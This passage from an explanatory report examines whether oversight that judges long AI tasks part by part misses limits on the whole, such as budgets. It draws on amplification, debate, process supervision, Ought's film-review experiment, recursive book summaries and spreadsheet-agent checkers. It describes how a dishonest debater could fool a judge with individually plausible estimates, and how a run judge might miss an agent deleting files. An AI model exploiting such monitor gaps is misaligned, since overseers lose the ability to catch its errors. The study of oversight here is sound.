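This is because each day's plan already has the best balance of quality and cost at that price. Another trip can gain quality only by spending more, and each extra dollar can add at most λ points. With a price of λ = 0.11 and $40 unspent, no trip within budget can be more than 4.4 points better, and in this case none is better at all.

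Sometimes no price leads to the best plan. In the earlier knapsack example, the best plan is to buy the two $60 upgrades, worth 5 points each, and skip the $80 upgrade, worth 8 points. But any price low enough to make the $60 upgrades worth buying also makes the $80 upgrade worth buying, and all three together cost $200. With $120 of slack, the best plan that a price can produce is the $80 upgrade alone, for 8 points instead of 10.

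Identical days cause a similar problem. If all three upgrades are worth 8 points, any price below 0.1 leads to an upgrade on every day, and any price above it leads to none. At exactly 0.1, upgrading and not upgrading are equally good on each day, so someone has to choose which day gets the upgrade.

The next table shows the quality each method achieves in the three main cases. For the running total, we assume that each day's plan includes any upgrade that passes the forecast, starting with day 1.

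| Method | Upgrades worth 10, 8, 6 | Upgrades worth 6, 8, 10 | Upgrades costing $80, $60, $60 and worth 8, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total with forecast | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Best price that fits the budget | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Best possible plan | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The days can find the best possible plan in every case if they pass on more than a single number. The later days can report the best quality they could achieve with each amount of money. When the upgrades are worth 6, 8 and 10 points, days 2 and 3 together report:

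| Money left for days 2 and 3 | Best quality |
|---|---|
| under $520 | impossible |
| $520 to $599 | 0 |
| $600 to $679 | 10 |
| $680 or more | 18 |

If the first day is plain, $640 is left and the trip earns 10 points in total, compared with $560 and 6 points if it is pleasant, so the first day should be plain. The forecast of $260 per day contains only the first line of this table, which shows when the trip becomes impossible, while the full table also shows what the remaining money could buy later.

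Programs use such tables, like the one for the knapsack problem, to solve problems exactly with tree decompositions, but the tables grow as more rules link the days.

### Dividing puzzles for a language model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether tree decompositions are useful for dividing a language model's work. Their method, ACONIC, translates a task into a constraint satisfaction problem, and ordinary software then divides the constraint graph into bags that are as small as possible. One test used SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles written as stories. To solve a puzzle, an agent has to assign true or false to each of several statements so that every condition in the story holds.

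The agent proposed values over several rounds. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, it saw all the conditions in every round. With ACONIC, it saw only the conditions from one bag at a time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Model | All conditions | ACONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.5 | 36.5 |

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude on a random half of the puzzles and Llama on all of them. With Llama, they also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial answers and keeps the most promising ones. This method solved 34.8% of the puzzles when given all the conditions, so a wider search brought most of the same improvement.

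However, ACONIC used far fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. On a smaller sample, it used about 19,000 per puzzle, compared with 210,000, and solved 29.3% of the puzzles, compared with 26.8%. A third method, which divided the puzzles without using the constraint graph, solved 22.0%. This was the same as the standard prompt, but the method used more than five times as many tokens. These results suggest that where a task is divided matters, although the differences are small. The percentages would fit a sample of only 41 puzzles, in which case ACONIC solved one more than Tree of Thoughts and three more than the third method.

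The experiment doesn't show that an agent can rely on local checks alone. In every round, software with access to the whole puzzle checked whether any condition was still broken and reported the result to the agent. The agent with the standard prompt received this report too, so the report alone can't explain ACONIC's advantage. But with ACONIC, the software also found a broken condition and showed the agent the bag that contained it. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing the agent where the fault was. In a fairer comparison, the agent with the standard prompt would see all the conditions, with the broken one marked.

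Both models are also old, and Zhou and colleagues note that an ordinary solver can solve these puzzles directly. Dividing by treewidth would not help with a budget at first, because the single limit puts every cost in the same bag. Someone would have to add running totals to the problem before the software could find smaller parts.

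## What does this predict for oversight that divides a long task?

The planning results suggest that people or models who judge a long piece of AI work part by part will sometimes approve work that breaks a limit on the whole. For a stated limit on a sum, such as a budget, one extra check of the total should solve most of the problem. Judges are more likely to miss conflicts between assumptions that nobody wrote down. Much of this is inference, because the planning benchmarks test whether agents can make a plan, not whether separate judges can assess one. The experiments that divided the judging used film reviews, novels and spreadsheets, and none asked the judges to enforce a limit that several parts shared.

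### Amplification

Some tasks are too long or too specialised for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method for such tasks. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones that would help to answer it. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, which should be better than what it would have produced alone, and the process repeats with the improved model.

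Each copy answers its own question independently, so a limit on the whole has to come from the person who divides the task. In one of the paper's examples, a person compares two public transit designs by asking which is more useful, what risks each has and what each would cost in total. The cost question then splits into construction, maintenance and other items. Amplification can therefore handle a shared limit if somebody asks about it.

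The wording of the smaller questions also matters. Suppose the person overseeing the three-day trip with a $900 budget asks of each day, "Is this a good choice at under $350?" The copies can truthfully answer yes for three pleasant days, and the person never learns that the trip costs $1,020. If the person instead asks what each day costs, each answer is $340, and the person only has to add them up to see that the trip is over budget.

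In one of the paper's experiments, a model learned to calculate sums this way. It had a table that listed a value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. A typical question was to find the sum of the values for the 16 strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be 0 or 1. This question splits into two, one with the first star set to 0 and one with it set to 1, whose answers add up to the full sum. The model learned this task and four others almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers.

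Amplification can handle sums, but a hand-written program chose the smaller questions in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide real tasks well. They also note that solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. In their method, the division only produces training data, so the trained model can learn to treat the problem as a whole.

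### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, instead propose that two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and that a person then judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

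The paper describes a procedure for sums that shows why this might work. An agent states the total for a list and for each half of it. If the total for the list is wrong, the total for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single item, which the judge looks up.

Suppose a trip with two pleasant days and a plain one costs $940, but an agent claims it costs $890. The agent says that the first two days cost $630 and the third $260, and the opponent challenges the first two days. The agent then says that the first day costs $340 and the second $290. The opponent challenges the second day, and the judge looks up its price and finds that it is $340. For a trip with 30 prices, it takes at most five such splits to reach a single price. With running totals, every day needed its own checker. Here one judge looks up one price,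 but the opponent must know all the prices.

Irving and colleagues write that this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the parts, but that it may not work in general. They also write that it can fail when a process involves chance, because a dishonest agent can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the result is extremely unlikely.

The same could happen with cost estimates. Suppose a trip has 30 small expenses, such as taxis and lunches, and each is equally likely to cost anything from $20 to $40. An agent estimates $22 for each, or $660 total. A judge who checks any one estimate will find it plausible, but the expected total is $900, and if the costs vary independently, the real total will almost certainly exceed $800. Halving the list doesn't help, because no single estimate is clearly wrong. The opponent would have to point out that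 all 30 estimates are low. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar reply, in which the opponent shows that random variations don't cancel out as they should, but they doubt such evidence always exists.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small program, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters, who had each committed to an answer, chose them. A judge can evidently learn much more from a few parts when opponents select them, though recognising a digit is very different from enforcing a budget. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows theoretically that, for problems with a suitable debate procedure, arguing for the correct answer brings a higher expected reward, even for an agent with limited computing time.

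When an agent takes actions in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action. These debates can still reveal that a plan will break a shared limit, provided the opponent may refer to earlier bookings. It can then object that a second pleasant day leaves only $220 for the third, when the cheapest option costs $260. The opponent can't make that argument if the rules confine the debate to the merits of one booking.

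### Process supervision

In process supervision, a person or model gives feedback on every step of a piece of work, while outcome supervision judges only the result. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that judge agents' work, summarises the best-known evidence, which comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on steps trains better checkers than feedback on answers. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps was needed to get correct reasoning, even when it made little difference to the number of correct answers.

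Process supervision suits mathematics because a proof is correct if every line follows from the lines before it. But a series of sensible bookings can exceed a budget unless each step includes a running total. Process supervision can still enforce the budget if the judge sees all the earlier bookings and adds them up. It can't if the judge sees one booking at a time, or sees them all but only checks whether the latest is sensible.

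Steps can also be harder to judge than outcomes. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested divided judgement with people. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Other participants then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

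The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought chose the best settings for combining the ratings after seeing the data. With those settings, the method accepted ten true claims and one false one, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. With a different setting, it accepted nine of the false claims. Participants also varied widely in how they judged the same step, so the results are fragile.

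In eight of the nine false approvals, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The other expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed rebuttals only as quotations.

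Some judges had to decide whether the smaller claims together supported the main one, and they still missed the gap. So making someone responsible for combining the parts may not be enough when that takes judgement, which is much harder than adding up prices.

In other cases, the evidence against a claim was spread too thinly to quote. The words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a film was about high-school activists, but the review as a whole showed that the activists were adults. A rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters, while the relevant clues could be scattered across a 5,000-character review. A plan that exceeds its budget is similar, because no single part contains the fault. Spreading evidence this thinly can also lead judges to reject good work. For example, one paragraph made clear that the reviewer liked a film, although hardly any single sentence in it did.

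### Novels summarised in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to whole novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, about 200 per book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at higher levels was a set of earlier summaries, not the book. This saved a lot of work, since reading a book took more than 12 hours on average.

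Two people read each of 40 new books and rated the final summaries. The ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If the summary of one passage names the wrong murderer, the summary built from it can repeat the mistake and still match its input. The lower ratings are direct evidence that approving parts can overstate the quality of the whole, but the errors here are compounding ones, because somebody with the original passage could find the first mistake.

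Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that is closer to an aggregate limit. A novel may contain small signs of love or resentment in many chapters, each too minor to include in the chapter's summary. Every chapter summary can then be good while the summary of the book leaves out one of its main themes. They raise this as a possibility and did not measure it.

Missing context caused another kind of error. The model wrote that a man asking for the heroine's hand in *Pride and Prejudice* wanted to marry her, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. Wu and colleagues suggest letting judges consult the original text when the summaries are confusing. They didn't try this, partly because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, a limit that has since largely disappeared.

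### Agents' work checked during and after the task

A checker can also fail by rejecting good steps. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetMind*, tested an agent that edits spreadsheets. One model divides the task into subtasks, another edits the spreadsheet, and a third checks the result after each action. In one version, the checker judged whether the spreadsheet now satisfied the subtask. It rejected the result 76% of the time, and 95% of those rejections followed an action that had run successfully. Often the subtask was unfinished only because later steps were still to come. As a result, 39% of subtasks never finished, compared with 18% without a checker.

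Chen and colleagues then asked the checker only whether the latest action had achieved its own purpose. Negative verdicts fell to 4%, although the researchers also changed how the system handled rejected steps. This version of the checker raised the share of tasks solved by 4.5 percentage points.

These false alarms show that each check has to suit the stage of the work, not that separate checks miss broken limits. A budget is easy to monitor while the agent is working, because once the bookings exceed $900, another booking won't normally bring the total down. But a requirement to visit at least two museums remains unmet until the agent has booked the second one, so a checker that tests for it after every step will reject good bookings.

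Dividing the spreadsheet tasks also made some failures easier to notice. The share of tasks that ended with a wrong result that looked finished fell from 33% to 25% when a model divided the work. Most of the difference turned into failures the system could report, such as a subtask that never finished. This counts against a general claim that division hides faults.

SheetMind limits the total number of model calls for a task and divides the remaining calls evenly among the remaining subtasks, so unused calls carry over. Replacing this even division with a common pool raised the share of tasks solved only from 29.0% to 30.3% with Llama 3.1 70B, a difference that could be chance. The software also allots every subtask at least two calls, so a long enough list of subtasks could exceed the limit it is meant to enforce.

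Model judges also rate single steps differently when they can see what came later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a model ranked 2,849 actions from 167 agent runs by how much each had contributed. The runs had about 17 actions each, and an action's rank changed by an average of 3.3 places when the judge saw the complete run instead of only what came before the action. In one household task, the judge gave more credit to some early steps once it saw that heating a mug depended on them. The change doesn't prove that the full-run rankings were better, but it shows that they used information that a step-by-step judge lacks.

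Some developers therefore show the judge the whole run. After extensive trials, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, settled on a judge that assesses a run in one request, even though a run can have hundreds of steps. But *AgentHorizon* (2026) warns that a judge of long runs may confirm that the requested output exists and overlook one action that makes the run unacceptable. An agent might, for example, produce the right report but delete somebody's files on the way, so individual actions still need to be checked even when a judge sees the whole run.

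*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) combines the two. A model first records what each step changed. In a final pass, it lists every condition stated in the request and checks each against those records and the last screen. The list would include a stated budget, but to check it the model needs records that include the prices. A note such as "booked a well-rated hotel" would not be enough.

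### Four predictions

The planning results and these experiments support four predictions to different degrees:

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| Approval of the parts overstates the quality of the whole, especially with little slack and many branches | gap observed; effects of slack and branches inferred |
| One check of the total catches most breaches of a stated limit on a sum | observed when agents plan; inferred for divided oversight |
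| Unstated shared assumptions escape | inferred; related failures observed |
| Rewarding parts alone gives no pressure to respect the total | untested |

### How slack and the number of branches matter

*HiMAP-Travel* found a gap between results for the parts and results for the whole, as did Wu and colleagues. In *HiMAP-Travel*, the planners almost always reported that their days were feasible, but only about half of the trips passed. Neither gap shows how much a shared limit contributes, because faults inside the parts also made the whole worse.

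A calculation can isolate the effect of the limit. Suppose that several branches of a task each choose between a plain option and one that costs $80 more. Each branch picks the expensive option half the time, independently of the others, and its judge approves both. The table shows how many of the approved plans stay within the overall budget:

| Branches | Slack of $80 in total | Slack of $20 per branch | Slack of $60 per branch |
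|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 31% | 94% |
| 8 | 4% | 14% | 96% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 4% | 99% |

Adding branches makes a plan more likely to exceed its budget only if the slack doesn't grow enough to cover the branches' average extra spending. Here the average branch spends $40 more than necessary. With $60 of slack per branch, larger plans are safer because high and low spending increasingly cancel out as the number of branches grows.

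The result also depends on how often each branch picks the expensive option. If a branch does so nine times out of ten, it spends an average of $72 more than necessary, which is more than the largest slack in the table. The share of plans within budget then falls from 34% with four branches to 7% with 16. Copies of the same model are likely to share such habits. No experiment on oversight has varied the slack or the number of branches while holding everything else constant.

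### What one check of the total can do

In the same example, someone who receives the final cost of each branch can find every overspend by adding the costs up. Planning systems already benefit from checks like this, including the spending filter in *State-Centric Decision Process*. The prediction for oversight follows from arithmetic if the costs are complete and correct.

A check of the total cost can show that a trip is $40 over budget, which is enough to withhold approval, but it doesn't show which day to change to repair the plan. If the agent pays for each booking as it goes, a check at the end is also too late to prevent the overspending. To prevent it, the judge needs a running total and a forecast of the remaining costs.

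### Two branches with different numbers of travellers

Suppose a couple with two children wants a long weekend away for at most $1,500. An agent divides the work between two branches. Its instruction to the first mentions only the couple, so that branch books two return flights at $220 each. The second branch has information about the children and books two rooms for three nights, at $120 per room per night.

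| | Flights | Rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as submitted | $440 | $720 | $1,160 |
| Same plan for four travellers | $880 | $720 | $1,600 |
| Same plan for two travellers | $440 | $360 | $800 |

The judge who checks the flights sees two correct tickets for a couple, and the judge who checks the rooms sees enough beds for a family. Whoever adds up the costs gets $1,160, well within the budget. All three approve the plan, but the children have no flights, and buying them would bring the cost to $1,600.

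The remedy is easy to apply once somebody thinks of it. If each branch has to report the number of travellers it planned for, anyone who compares the two numbers will notice that they differ. But comparing those numbers won't show that one branch quoted prices with tax and the other without it.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, give an example from office work as an illustration, not a measured result. An agent cancels a cheap, rarely used software subscription to close a budget gap, but a tool the company is keeping depends on it. The subtask succeeds and the budget balances, but the other tool stops working.

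The closest experimental evidence comes from Ought's judges, who often failed to notice missing support for a claim. Nobody appears to have tested how often separate judges approve branches whose assumptions conflict with each other. The mobile-agent method would probably miss such conflicts too, because its final pass lists only the conditions stated in the request.

### Rewarding the parts

Suppose that an agent learns by trial and reward on the three-day trip. A pleasant day earns 10 points, a plain day earns none, and the reward is the sum:

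reward = q₁ + q₂ + q₃

Here qᵢ is the quality of day i. Each term depends on only one day, so the agent gets the most points by choosing the pleasant option every day. That trip costs $1,020 and scores 30 points, while the best trip within the budget scores 10. Training on this reward would push the agent towards overspending. If the judges happened to prefer cheap days, the same kind of reward would keep the trip within budget.

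A penalty of more than 20 points for exceeding $900 would make one pleasant day the best choice. Deducting points from each day's score for every dollar spent, as in the earlier comparison of shares, totals and prices, can have a similar effect. Penalizing only the booking that crosses the limit works less well. After two pleasant days, both options for the third day exceed the budget, so the agent gets the penalty either way. The agent needs the correction on the second day, when a judge with a forecast of total spending could give it.

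The book experiment trained on parts in this sense. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary as a separate task, so the model got no extra reward when its summary of a passage helped the summary of the book. They did not compare this with a version that shared the reward, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction.

Amplification and debate do not have to reward only the parts of a task. In amplification, the model also trains on the combined answer, and the person producing that answer can take the budget into account. Irving and colleagues note that debate gives feedback on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback on each step, though either method can be set up differently.

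Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on 363 long office tasks, using a program to score the final state of each task against several criteria. They compared runs from before and after training and report that the trained model kept to higher-level requirements more reliably during detailed work. This fits the idea that rewarding the whole task helps a model keep to such requirements. But they had no overall measure of this ability and did not train a comparison model on rewards for the parts.

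### How far the planning results carry over

The failure rates on travel benchmarks can't be used to predict how often an overseer will miss an overspend, because a planner has to find a good trip and an overseer only has to judge one. Missing information, however, limits overseers as well as planners. Someone who sees only Tuesday's bookings can't add up the week's spending, however skilled they are. The predictions about slack and unstated assumptions depend on this lack of information, so they could hold even if overseers are more reliable than planners.

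GPT-5.6's results in TREK suggest that stronger reasoning has also made broken budgets less common, and training on long tasks may reduce them further. When agents submit fewer bad plans, approved plans improve even if the judges contribute nothing. Suppose that judges of the parts approve every plan. If 10% of submitted plans are over budget, then 10% of approved plans are too. If a better agent submits only 2% over budget, the share among approved plans also falls to 2%, with no help from the judges.

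The failures that remain may also be harder to notice. With SheetMind, GPT-3.5 left about 75 of the 221 spreadsheet tasks unfinished, GPT-5-mini 39 and GPT-5 about 26, calculated from the published failure rates. The number of tasks that failed because of wrong values hardly changed, at about 31, 26 and 29. The stronger models mostly reduced the failures that were easy to notice. This suggests that better agents will still need checking, although wrong values in a spreadsheet are a different kind of failure from broken budgets.

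The objection that benchmark budgets are often tight by design is largely right, since checking each part separately is enough when the slack covers every combination of choices. However, a generous limit protects a user only if the agent leaves some of it unused. An agent that tries to get the most out of a budget will usually end up close to the limit, where small errors or conflicting assumptions can push the plan over.

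Debate is the best answer to the prediction that divided judgement misses overspending. If the plan states a total, an opponent who knows the prices can lead the judge to the false entry, or list the items and add them up. An opponent could also expose the conflict in the family's trip by saying that the flights are for two people and the rooms for four, which the judge can confirm from two bookings. But the opponent needs access to both branches and must be free to raise the point. In Ought's experiment, the experts who wrote the rebuttals had read the entire review but could answer only with quotations.
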